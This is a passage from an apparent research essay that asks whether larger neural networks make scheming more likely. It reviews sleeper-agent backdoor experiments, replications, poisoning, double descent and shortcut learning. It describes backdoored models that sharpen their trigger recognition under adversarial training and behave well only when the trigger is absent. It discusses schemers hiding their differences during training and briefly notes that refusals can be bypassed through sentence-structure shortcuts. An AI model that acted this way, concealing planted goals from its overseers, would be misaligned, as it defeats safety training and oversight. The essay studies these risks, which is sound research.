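**Spare capacity.** Hubinger's main hypothesis, he told AXRP, is that deceptive reasoning is a lot for a small model to keep track of, so regularization, the pressure in training toward simpler solutions, removes it. A larger model has the capacity to keep it. This predicts that small models should lose elaborate behaviors first, and adding the reasoning did make small models' backdoors easier to remove. But spare capacity only explains why the reasoning doesn't weaken a large model's backdoor, not why it makes the backdoor harder to remove.

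The simplest backdoors also need very little capacity. Morris and colleagues measured a storage rate of 3.6 bits per parameter, which gives a model with 0.5 billion parameters room for about 1.8 billion bits. A rule that links one marker to one sentence should take up a tiny fraction of that, and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did learn such a rule. A better test of whether spare capacity protects backdoors would keep model size fixed and vary how much else the model has learned. If spare capacity does protect them, backdoors should become easier to remove as the model learns more.

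**Less forgetting.** Quintin Pope, a researcher who doubts that the study says much about scheming, argued that bigger models simply suffer less from catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning during new training. If so, harmless planted habits and ordinary skills should also last longer in larger models. The evidence on this is mixed:

- *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which larger pretrained models forgot less, perhaps because their internal representations overlapped less.
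- *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that small models could lose up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while larger ones kept more.
- *RL's Razor* (2025) found the same trade-off between learning a new task and keeping old abilities at every size it tested.
- *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most abilities, though smaller models did lose more of their ability to cite sources.

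Forgetting and capacity are also hard to separate, since *Scaling Laws for Forgetting* attributes larger models' better memory to their greater capacity. Hubinger replied to Pope that size was only part of the result, and that teaching models to reason about deception also had a large effect. A general resistance to forgetting would not explain why that reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in large models and less persistent in small ones.

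A larger model may distinguish more precisely between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, so that training on one kind barely affects its behavior on the other. If so, larger models should show the backdoor behavior less often when the trigger is absent. Their backdoors should no longer survive better than those in smaller models when the safety training includes the trigger. Training that changes all of a model's answers should also affect the backdoor, even if the training inputs don't contain the trigger.

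Each prediction has some support. In the Qwen replication, false alarms mostly became rarer with size, and training that included the trigger removed the backdoor at every size. In the replication with Meta's models, pirate training often stopped the backdoor behavior where training on ordinary helpful answers had not, presumably because the model learned to talk like a pirate everywhere. The backdoor came back when the experimenters trained the pirate models to talk normally again, so pirate training had only suppressed it.

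The results of adversarial training in Anthropic's study also fit this explanation. Partway through training, the models' private reasoning began to contain statements that the marker was missing and that they should therefore behave. The models had learned to recognize the trigger more exactly and had kept the backdoor. Adversarial training also failed on the models that wrote no reasoning, but Hubinger says it is less clear what happened in them.

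Clean examples can even help to create a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to produce a backdoor alone but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task in the same format. The model learned from the clean examples that the trigger set the poisoned ones apart. Safety training without the trigger might provide the same contrast, though Clarke and colleagues trained on both kinds of examples together, not one after the other.

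*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that overlap between triggers affects whether a backdoor survives. The researchers planted a second backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model that already had one, and this erased the first about 56% of the time. The original behavior survived intact only when the two triggers were of different types, never when they were of the same type, such as two place names. Further training removed most of the surviving backdoors but left some internal signs that the model recognized the original trigger. The experiment used one model size, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show that larger models have more of it.

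Larger models may also be **better at reasoning** about how to protect a planted goal. This would explain why reasoning about deception helped the backdoor survive only in large models, which the other explanations don't easily account for. The reasoning did influence the models' behavior. When Anthropic's researchers edited a model's reasoning so that it planned to write insecure code in 2023 and secure code in 2024, the model followed the edited plan.

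Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because backdoors also tended to survive better in larger normal models, which didn't use it. The distilled models kept their backdoors without writing out any reasoning, and researchers don't know whether they did something similar internally. In the replication with Meta's models, backdoors were easier to remove from distilled models than from normal ones.

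The explanation that larger models learn sharper triggers fits the widest range of these experiments, but the only direct evidence that triggers get sharper with size comes from one small replication, which tested models only up to 7 billion parameters. More than one of these mechanisms could also operate in the same model. The size trend is therefore weak evidence for the spare capacity explanation in particular.

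### From persistence to creation

Even if spare capacity did explain the trend, the counting argument for scheming would need something more. An unwanted component ends up in a finished model only if training creates it and later training fails to remove it:

chance of an unwanted component = chance that training creates it × chance that it survives

Anthropic's researchers planted the backdoor, which set the chance of its being created to 1, and then measured its chance of surviving. Suppose training creates such a component on its own once in 10,000 runs. Raising its chance of survival from 10% to 100% would raise the overall chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. That is a tenfold increase, but the overall chance still depends on how often training creates the component, which no planting experiment can measure. Unwanted behavior does arise without planting, but measuring how often requires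 other kinds of study.

Anthropic's researchers thought it implausible that gradient descent would naturally produce a separate backdoor unrelated to performance in training. They found it more plausible that training could produce deceptive reasoning that causes a model to perform well, because training would then reward the reasoning along with the performance. This counts against the idea that a scheming routine might appear in an idle part of the network, but not against the idea that a goal that drives good performance might emerge.

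In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, Thane Ruthenis describes a related objection he expects from optimists. They would argue that SGD leaves a model some slack, which somebody could arrange into a deceptive scheme, but that without an intelligent agent to arrange it, the slack would probably fill with something close to noise. On this view, extra capacity gives an attacker more slack to use but makes accidental scheming hardly more likely.

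The experiment weakens one argument against scheming, that training will remove the extra thinking scheming requires. A backdoored model also does unnecessary work, because it has to check for its trigger. Joshua Clymer, another researcher quoted in the commentary, took the backdoor's survival under reinforcement learning as early evidence that training puts only weak pressure on models to drop such work. But he noted that supervised fine-tuning had removed more of the behavior, and that more complex reasoning might be easier to remove. Pretraining also lasts longer than safety training, so it might remove what fine-tuning leaves in place.

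Hubinger argues from this result that if standard training can't reliably remove deception once it exists, confidence in safety has to rest on reasons why training would not create it. Nora Belrose, a critic of the counting argument, replies that a backdoor is a poor model for a schemer because it has one narrow trigger. A schemer would pursue its goal in many situations, which would give safety training many more chances to find and change the behavior. Hubinger responds that his models pursued their planted goals in some situations unlike those in their training.

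Belrose also objects to the argument that training will produce a backdoor because a great many backdoors are possible. She thinks this argument "proves way too much", because the same reasoning predicts that most networks overfit, or merely memorize their training data.

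## Why do larger networks not simply overfit?

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data and so does badly on new data. Belrose points out that we would expect overfitting from counting possible models, yet larger networks usually do better on new data. The claim that more parameters can yield simpler solutions comes mainly from attempts to explain this.

Traditional statistics predicts a trade-off between bias, the error from a model too rigid to capture the real pattern, and variance, the error from a model too sensitive to its particular training data. Adding parameters lowers bias and raises variance, so error on new data should fall and then rise in a U shape.

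### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that the U-shaped curve of test error against model size is only the first part of a longer curve, called double descent. Test error peaks around the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit its training data exactly. As the model grows further, the error falls again, typically to below the bottom of the U.

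Belkin and colleagues trained a simple model on 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits. The model computed fixed random features of each picture and learned how much weight to give each feature. With 10,000 features, as many as there were pictures, it fitted the training set but could not classify new digits. With more features, its accuracy on new digits recovered and then exceeded that of every model with fewer than 10,000 features.

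Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same curve in modern image classifiers and in transformers trained to translate. They define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of training examples on which it gets close to zero error. This depends on the length of training and the data as well as the number of parameters. Test error peaks where effective model complexity is about equal to the size of the training set.

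More data can therefore make a model worse by moving it into the peak. Some of the translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. Longer training can also make a large network's test error rise to a peak and then fall, although *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) argues that this has a separate cause, since it also happens in networks that are not overparameterized. The peaks were highest when Nakkiran and colleagues had given some of the pictures wrong labels. With correct labels, CIFAR-10 produced only a plateau, but CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, still produced a peak.

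"Deep Double Descent" gives an informal explanation. When a network is just large enough to fit its training data, effectively only one model fits, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels makes it do badly on new pictures. A larger network can fit the same data in many ways, and SGD finds one that fits the wrong labels and still does well on new pictures.

### A regression with more unknowns than data points

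Linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose the true rule is to add two inputs together, so that the correct weight on each is 1. There are two training examples:

- Example A has inputs 1 and 1, and the answer 2.
- Example B has inputs 1 and 1.1. The answer should be 2.1, but a measurement error of 0.5 has made it 2.6.

A model with two weights has to solve two equations:

w₁ + w₂ = 2

w₁ + 1.1w₂ = 2.6

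Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.1w₂ = 0.6, so the only exact fit is w₁ = −4 and w₂ = 6. For a new example with inputs 1 and 2, this model predicts 8, but the right answer is 3.

Now add a third input that has nothing to do with the true answer. It happens to be 0 in example A and 1 in example B, so the second equation becomes w₁ + 1.1w₂ + w₃ = 2.6. There are now infinitely many exact fits, because any number t gives one:

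(w₁, w₂, w₃) = (−4 + 10t, 6 − 10t, t)

Setting t to 0 gives the old fit. Setting it to 0.5 gives (1, 1, 0.5), which is the true rule plus a third weight that fits the measurement error.

Gradient descent that starts with all the weights at zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Each step changes the weights by a combination of the two training inputs, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1.1, 1). The exact fits differ from each other only along the direction (10, −10, 1), which is at right angles to both inputs, so no step moves the weights that way. The final weights therefore have no component in that direction, while every other exact fit has one, which gives it a larger norm. *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) sketches a proof for the general case.

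The table shows the smallest-norm fit as inputs are added. The fourth input, also irrelevant, is 1 in example A and 0 in example B. Both extra inputs are 0 in the new example.

| Weights | Smallest-norm fit | Norm | Prediction for the new example (correct answer: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4, 6 | 7.21 | 8.00 |
| 3 | 0.98, 1.02, 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.02 |
| 4 | 0.87, 0.94, 0.69, 0.18 | 1.47 | 2.76 |

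Adding an input can never raise the smallest norm, because giving the new input a weight of zero keeps the old fit. But the prediction may not improve, and the fourth input makes it slightly worse. In a larger example, Belkin and colleagues fitted curves to 10 data points. When they went from 40 random features to 4,000, the norm (scaled for the number of features) fell from about 695 to about 159. The curve was jagged with 40 features and looked much smoother with 4,000.

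Schaeffer and colleagues identify three conditions that together produce the peak at the threshold, and the two-weight model meets all of them. The training inputs vary only slightly in some direction (the second input is 1 or 1.1), the training answers contain something the model can't explain (the error of 0.5), and the new example lies far out in that direction (its second input is 2). The second weight is wrong by 5, which is the error of 0.5 divided by the difference of 0.1 between the training inputs. In three real datasets, the peak disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues removed any one of the conditions.

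The starting point matters as much as the number of weights. If the three-weight model started at (10, −10, 1) instead of zero, gradient descent would end at about (10.98, −8.98, 1.50). These weights also fit both training examples exactly, but they predict about −7 for the new one. Gradient descent doesn't change whatever the data leave unconstrained. If a network behaved similarly, training would tend neither to build an unwanted component in its spare capacity nor to remove one that was already there. This is at least consistent with the survival of planted backdoors.

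### Benign overfitting

The three-weight model memorized a measurement error and still made a good prediction. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the smallest-norm fit can do this in general. The number of directions in the data that hardly matter for prediction must far exceed the number of training examples. The fit can then absorb the noise in those directions, with little effect on its predictions.

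Many such directions help because they spread the noise thinly. If a single extra input absorbs the error of 0.5, any new example in which that input is 1 will be off by 0.5. If 100 extra inputs share the error equally, each contributes only 0.005. In a new example, their contributions are as likely to be negative as positive, so they mostly cancel and leave a typical error of about 0.05. But the extra inputs must also be weak overall, or the fit will spread some of the real pattern over them too, as happened when the fourth input lowered the weights on the two real inputs to 0.87 and 0.94.

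Bartlett and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply directly to deep networks, even very wide ones that behave almost like linear models. In linear regression, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that the result can also depend on which norm the fit minimizes and how the data are distributed. Extra parameters make benign overfitting possible, but whether it happens depends on how well the preference for small weights suits the data.

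### How many parameters the data determine

In a deep network, the number of parameters that the training data pin down can be far smaller than the total. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, estimate it with effective dimensionality:

effective dimensionality = sum of λ / (λ + z) over all directions

Each λ measures how sharply the training error curves upward when the parameters move in one direction, and z is a positive constant. A sharply curved direction adds about 1 to the sum and a flat one adds about 0. With z = 1 and curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.01, the sum is 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.01, so this three-parameter model has an effective dimensionality of about 1.9.

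Maddox and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-100. Among those large enough to reach near-zero training error, the wider ones had lower effective dimensionality and did better on test images. Wide but shallow networks had high effective dimensionality and overfitted, so size alone was not enough to prevent overfitting. Effective dimensionality also changes when the same network is parameterized differently, so it can only be used to compare networks of the same kind.

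They also moved the parameters of trained networks along the flat directions and found that predictions hardly changed on either training or test images. This suggests that such moves do not affect a network's behavior, in which case they could not turn it into a schemer.

However, the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures. In the regression above, moving the weights by (10, −10, 1) changes neither training prediction but lowers the prediction for inputs 1 and 2 by 10. Moving a network's weights along its flat directions could likewise change its predictions for pictures from a different source.

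### Preferring simple solutions without ruling out others

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this requires a new theory of learning. One way to avoid overfitting is to use a model that can't represent complicated solutions. Another is to use one that can represent almost anything but bias it toward simple solutions, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. His example is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵ and a penalty on each term that increases with its power. If the data lie on a straight line, the model fits a straight line, and it uses the higher powers only when the data require them. In his tests, this model did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of the same size, at every dataset size he tried.

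Wilson connects this preference to mathematical guarantees about error on new data. For an error rate between 0 and 1, one such guarantee is roughly:

error on new data ≤ training error + √((C × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples, C is the size of the trained model in bits after compression, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million examples and δ = 5%, a model that compresses to 100,000 bits has an error rate on new data at most 18.6 percentage points above its training error. If it compresses to 10,000 bits, the gap is at most 5.9 points. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. Wilson cites a guarantee of this type that an image classifier with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

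A larger network therefore gets a better guarantee if it fits the data equally well and compresses to a smaller file. Wilson reports that larger networks often compress further, and that some recent guarantees for language models get tighter as the models grow. He also cites *Larger Language Models Provably Generalize Better*, a 2025 paper by Finzi and colleagues, as showing that such guarantees can describe the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate a language model's error to its size and amount of training data. Wilson says it is still an open question why larger networks compress better. His leading suggestion is that simple solutions take up a growing share of the volume of parameter space as networks grow.

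These guarantees provide little evidence about scheming, because they limit average error on inputs like those in training. A model that misbehaves on one input in a million could satisfy almost any of them, and a scheming model could also be highly compressible.

### Are larger models simpler?

Evan Hubinger drew a stronger conclusion from double descent in two posts from 2019. In *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, he argues that SGD has almost no choice at the threshold, where perhaps only one realistic model fits the data. Past the threshold it can choose among many, so its inductive biases decide the outcome. The follow-up, *Inductive biases stick around*, takes the argument further:

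1. Past the threshold, small and large models both have zero training error.
2. The larger ones do better on new data, and a better fit to the training data can't be the reason.
3. They must therefore match SGD's inductive biases better.
4. If those biases approximately favor simplicity, the larger models are simpler.

Hubinger limits the claim to models with zero training error on the same dataset. When training error is above zero, he accepts that larger models can be more complex. He means that a larger network has less "essential complexity" once one somehow ignores the random noise in its weights. He doesn't mean that its exact description is shorter, since the weights contain a lot of that noise.

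Hubinger did not find this reassuring. He thinks training may favor mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal, because a search procedure is a compact way to produce good behavior. His argument implies that simplicity will still matter as networks grow, so this concern won't fade with scale. He also suggests that a strong bias toward simplicity could favor deceptive models.

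One commenter objected that double descent appears only when people train for far longer than they need to, and that with early stopping (ending training when error on held-out data stops improving), performance simply improves with size. Nakkiran and colleagues largely agree, having found that the effect often disappears with the best stopping time, although it remained for one type of network on CIFAR-100. Larger models still do better with early stopping, but step 2 of Hubinger's argument no longer holds because the models stop at different training errors. A larger model may do better just because it has learned more of the real pattern.

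Another objection concerns the word "simple", which can mean that a function is smooth or that it has a short description. The commenter's examples are a random walk, which is smooth but needs a long description, and a tall square wave, which has sudden jumps but a short description. Penalizing large weights makes a model smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights shortens the description without making the model smoother. The small norms in regression are evidence of smoothness, as is the finding in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) that a network's sensitivity to small changes in its input also follows a double descent. Hubinger's argument about mesa-optimizers, however, relies on simplicity in the sense of short descriptions.

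Wilson cites work in which larger models past the threshold compressed to smaller files, which partly explains why they don't simply overfit. But a compressible network doesn't necessarily contain a search procedure. The commenter compares inferring search from compressibility to concluding that an animal is probably a dog because cats and dogs are both mammals.

A third commenter asked whether the peak would still appear if one averaged the predictions of many plausible models instead of using the single model that SGD finds. Cheng and Spiegel (2026) tested something close to this in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a noisy version of SGD designed to sample from the plausible models, ran it from eight random starts, and averaged the predictions. With 20% of the labels randomized, single networks trained by ordinary SGD showed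 the usual peak in test loss, but the averaged predictions showed no pronounced peak.

With completely random labels, the single networks had a mean test loss of 8.66 near the peak, while their average had a loss of 2.30. A model that gives all ten classes equal probability also scores 2.30, which is the best possible score when the labels are random. The single networks made confident wrong predictions, and averaging canceled most of that confidence. Averaging ordinary SGD networks also helped with 20% random labels, where averages of 32 or more networks removed a rise in error between two widths. Averages of 16 did not remove the equivalent rise when all the labels were random.

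This suggests that double descent is better evidence about the spread between models than about their simplicity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise attributes double descent largely to variance, which rises sharply near the threshold and can fall again beyond it. In the regression, adding the third weight increases the number of exact fits from one to infinity but makes the fit that gradient descent reaches much less sensitive to the measurement error.

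### What carries over to language models

Most of this theory concerns models that fit their training data exactly, which large language models don't do in pretraining. Belkin and colleagues raised the same issue about ImageNet, a collection of about a million pictures in a thousand classes. They estimated that a network might need around a billion parameters to fit it exactly, more than many networks in use had, and thought the old U-shaped curve was a better guide in such cases. Jeffares and van der Schaar note in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggest that early stopping and other restraints on overfitting may be why.

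Language models can also show the effect. Nakkiran and colleagues found it in translation models, and Morris and colleagues found it in small models. Both groups used datasets small enough for a model to fit or nearly fit.

A model that sees most of its data only once also has less opportunity to overfit. Its error on each new batch of text is an error on new data, and memorizing the batch helps later only if similar text appears again. The success of large language models in pretraining is therefore not very surprising, and it gives little support to Hubinger's inference. A larger model may predict text better because it has learned more patterns, including complicated ones.

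Inductive biases still matter wherever more than one solution fits the data. Another comment on Hubinger's post points out that their influence should decrease with dataset size for a fixed model size, and increase with model size for a fixed dataset. Developers usually increase both, so the net influence on a language model could increase or decrease.

Fine-tuning uses smaller datasets, so it may come closer to the conditions of the theory, although training by reward has no fixed set of answers to fit exactly. Fine-tuning also starts from a pretrained model instead of from zero. In linear regression, gradient descent from any starting point reaches the exact fit closest to that point. If fine-tuning works similarly, it would favor the smallest change that earns a good score, which wouldn't necessarily produce the simplest model. It would also leave what the model learned in pretraining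 unchanged in any direction that fine-tuning doesn't constrain.

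## When does added capacity favor an unintended solution?

A preference for simple solutions helps only when the simple solution is also the intended one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the example of a model that has to recognize strings made of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. If the training set contains only two such strings, a list of those two can be shorter than the general rule, and it fits the training data just as well.

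Researchers call a rule like this a shortcut. Many shortcuts rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in most of the training data but has no reliable connection to the right answer. For example, a classifier might learn to identify cows by the grass they stand on, and then fail on a cow standing on sand.

### Larger networks that do worse on the exceptions

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that making a network larger can strengthen its reliance on a shortcut. In Waterbirds, one of their two image datasets, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and about 95% of the training pictures show the bird on the matching background, water or land. In the other, a collection of celebrity photographs called CelebA, the model has to tell blond hair from other hair, and only about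 1% of the pictures show blond men.

A shortcut works for most of these pictures, so a model that uses it can have a low average error. Sagawa and colleagues therefore divided each dataset into four groups, such as waterbirds on land, and recorded the error on whichever group the model handled worst. They also reweighted the training data so that every group counted equally, however few pictures it contained. As the models grew, average error fell but worst-group error rose:

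| Dataset | Small model | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The small models could not fit all their training pictures. The large models fitted every picture, apparently by memorizing the exceptions in the smallest groups one by one, but did worst on new pictures from those groups.

Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. Added capacity therefore made reweighting, which had worked in small models, ineffective, but it did not create the shortcut.

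### A shortcut plus a list of exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues explain the result as follows:

1. The shortcut gives the right answer for most of the training data.
2. A small network that uses the shortcut gets the exceptions wrong. Reweighting makes those errors costly, so training pushes the network toward the intended feature.
3. A large network can memorize the exceptions from details peculiar to each picture. It then has no errors left for reweighting to magnify.
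4. Many solutions now fit the data exactly, and training favors those that memorize the fewest examples. If the intended feature is noisy, using it leaves more examples to memorize than using the shortcut does.

They analyzed this in a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. Its inputs are a core feature (the intended one), a spurious feature, and many noise features that it can use to identify individual examples. Suppose there are 100 training examples, and the core and spurious features are always +1 or −1. The spurious feature matches the answer in 95 examples. The core feature matches it in 80, failing in 19 of those 95 and in one of the other five.

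Training minimizes the norm of the weights while giving every example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. For simplicity, suppose that raising one example's score by c through the noise features adds c² to the squared norm and affects no other example. With a weight of 1 on the spurious feature, the five exceptions score −1, so each score must be raised by 2. With a weight of 1 on the core feature, 20 examples need the same increase.

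squared norm using the spurious feature = 1² + 5 × 2² = 21

squared norm using the core feature = 1² + 20 × 2² = 81

The best solution puts a weight of about 0.80 on the spurious feature and 0.16 on the core feature. When the two features disagree, the spurious one determines the prediction, so this model gets every new exception wrong and everything else right.

A small model with no noise features can't memorize anything. After reweighting, each exception counts as much as 19 ordinary examples, so the spurious feature is wrong for half of the weighted data and the core feature for only 20%. The small model therefore learns the core feature and has 20% error in both groups. If 5% of new examples are exceptions, the large model still has the lower average error, at 5% against 20%.

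In the general version of this model, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the squared norm of the shortcut solution grows with the number of exceptions, while the core solution's grows with the size of the whole dataset. Their theorem covers extreme cases, where at most one example in 2,001 is an exception. In simulations, bigger models did worse on the worst group when 10% of examples were exceptions, but only if the shortcut was also clear enough relative to the core feature. They did better on it when the groups were equally large.

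This suggests that discarding most of the ordinary examples could help. If the toy dataset keeps only five of them, with the core feature failing on one, the shortcut still requires a squared norm of 21, but the core feature requires 1² + 2 × 2² = 9. Sagawa and colleagues tried this on CelebA, keeping 3.4% of the training data. A large network then had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on the full dataset. Their average errors were about the same.

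Capacity made both kinds of solution possible, since the large network could have used the core feature and memorized whatever that feature got wrong. Training's bias toward memorizing less determined which kind it reached. This explanation does not depend on how many solutions of each kind there are.

The shortcut can be noisier than the core feature. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studied a reliable core feature that a model learns more slowly than the shortcut. A model that could not memorize learned the shortcut first, then switched to the core feature to fit the examples the shortcut got wrong. When the model could memorize, it reached zero training error without the core feature, so no error remained to drive further learning.

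Unlike these models, a schemer needs no list of exceptions, because it works out what earns reward in each case. The closer parallel is a model that has a mistaken goal and has memorized how to behave in the few training situations where pursuing that goal would score poorly.

### Ignoring the better feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that networks may use a simple feature even when more complicated ones predict better. In one of their artificial datasets, a single cutoff on the simple feature gives the right answer 95% of the time. Each complicated feature predicts the class perfectly, but the two classes alternate across seven bands of its values, so a network needs six cutoffs to use it.

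The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. Scrambling the complicated features made no difference. Yet when Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complicated ones and scored 100%, so they had enough capacity to do so. Tripling the networks' width hardly changed the result.

In another experiment, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck, and the digit always matched the vehicle. Four different image classifiers all learned to use the digit and ignore the photograph, although one of them classified 95.4% of the photographs correctly when trained on those alone.

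### What weakens the effect

Pretraining seems to help. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and language models of many sizes without reweighting the groups. Larger pretrained models did better on the worst group in Waterbirds and in MultiNLI, a test of how one sentence relates to another. Size made no difference for models trained from scratch. This is compatible with the earlier result from Sagawa and colleagues, who saw harm from size only when they reweighted the groups.

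How developers balance the data also matters. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained models of 3.4 to 101 million parameters. They balanced the classes, such as blond and not blond, which doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is. Larger models generally did better on the worst group when the balancing method was suitable, but with an unsuitable method or none, added size either made no difference or hurt performance on that group.

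Repeating examples from the rarer class or giving them more weight could backfire in long training runs, probably because the models overfitted a few examples they saw repeatedly. Increasing model size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 40 percentage points among models that had not fitted their training data exactly, compared with up to 12 points among those that had.

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which water birds always appeared on water and land birds always appeared on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when the birds appeared on plain gray. The network could recognize the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

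Kirichenko and colleagues then took networks trained on the usual data and retrained only the last layer, which combines the features into an answer, on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, with smaller gains on two language datasets. However, when they repeated the experiment with digits and vehicles, they could recover the vehicle feature if the digit predicted the label correctly 95% or 99% of the time, but not if it always did. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that retrained models were still susceptible to shortcuts.

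Retraining also requires examples where the shortcut and the intended feature disagree. For a schemer, those would be situations where it acts differently from a non-schemer, but a schemer tries to hide such differences during training.

### Does more data help?

According to Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, more data can move a network from a shortcut to the intended rule, and then past it. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training answers in as few bits as possible:

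total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example

N is the number of training examples, and the extra bits measure how far the rule's predictions fall short of the best possible. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.1 extra bits per example, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.01. A very complicated rule that also uses quirks of the data sources takes 10,000 bits and needs no extra bits. The total for each rule is its description length plus N times its extra bits per example. The shortcut has the lowest total up to 10,000 examples, the intended rule from there to 900,000, and the complicated rule beyond that. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with misleading colors and watermarks, and their networks switched features in the order it predicted.

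Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply a similar trade-off to AI alignment. They use Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to each region of parameter space according to how well its settings fit the data and how much room the good settings take up. For a simple solution that fits slightly worse than a complex one, the comparison is roughly:

ln(odds of the simple solution) = Δλ × ln n − Δℓ × n

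Here n is the number of training examples, Δℓ is the simple solution's extra error per example, and Δλ is the difference in complexity. Solutions in broad, flat regions count as simpler. If Δℓ is 0.01 and Δλ is 10, the simple solution is favored until there are about 9,100 examples.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that human values involve many particular rules and edge cases, so a strategy that complies on most training inputs could be both dangerous and simpler than an aligned one. Training might then settle on that strategy even if the aligned solution would have scored best. They expect aligned behavior to be more complex but don't measure this. SGD is not Bayesian inference, but they cite an experiment in which small transformers moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one during training, much as the formula would suggest.

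If a schemer performs exactly as well in training as an aligned model, Δℓ in the formula is zero. More data of the same kind then only increases the advantage of the simpler model, which could be either one. Network size doesn't appear in the formula, so added capacity matters only through the solutions it makes possible and their complexity.

### Shortcuts in recent language models

Language models in 2025 still relied on shortcuts. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies in which a person's surname often predicted facts such as their birth city. The stronger this link was, the fewer facts the models recalled correctly and the less often they said they didn't know when asked about unfamiliar people. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help. The researchers also asked factual questions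 of existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. These models were more confident, even in wrong answers, when the names in the question and answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models associate certain sentence structures with certain topics, and that users can exploit this to get around refusals. Its results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 are tentative because the experimenters could not confirm what data those models were trained on. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that handle both images and text on 124 misleading patterns, and the patterns often misled even the best models.

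Fine-tuning can introduce shortcuts too. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three fine-tuning methods on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained a spurious pattern. Models often, but not always, did worse with the 90% data, and no method was best on every task.

There is little evidence that size itself makes language models worse in this respect. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) found that larger models were more likely to exploit shortcuts in the examples given in a prompt. But a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so this may reflect a greater ability to detect patterns. The mechanism in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments requires a network that can memorize the exceptions in its training data, so it is more plausible in fine-tuning on small datasets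 than in pretraining.

### Agreement on the wrong solution

Shah and colleagues trained four classifiers with different architectures on digits and vehicles, and all four learned the same shortcut. In the artificial datasets, combining the predictions of independently trained networks did not remove the problem, because every network ignored the same complicated features. Three different types of network were also vulnerable to essentially the same small change in their inputs.

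Someone who compared these models only with each other would have found close agreement and might have taken it as a sign that they had learned the task. If added capacity leads separately trained language models to one solution, their agreement also wouldn't show that it is the intended one. To check, a tester needs inputs on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, such as a picture that pairs the digit for a car with a photograph of a truck.

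## Does fine-tuning a larger pretrained model involve fewer degrees of freedom?

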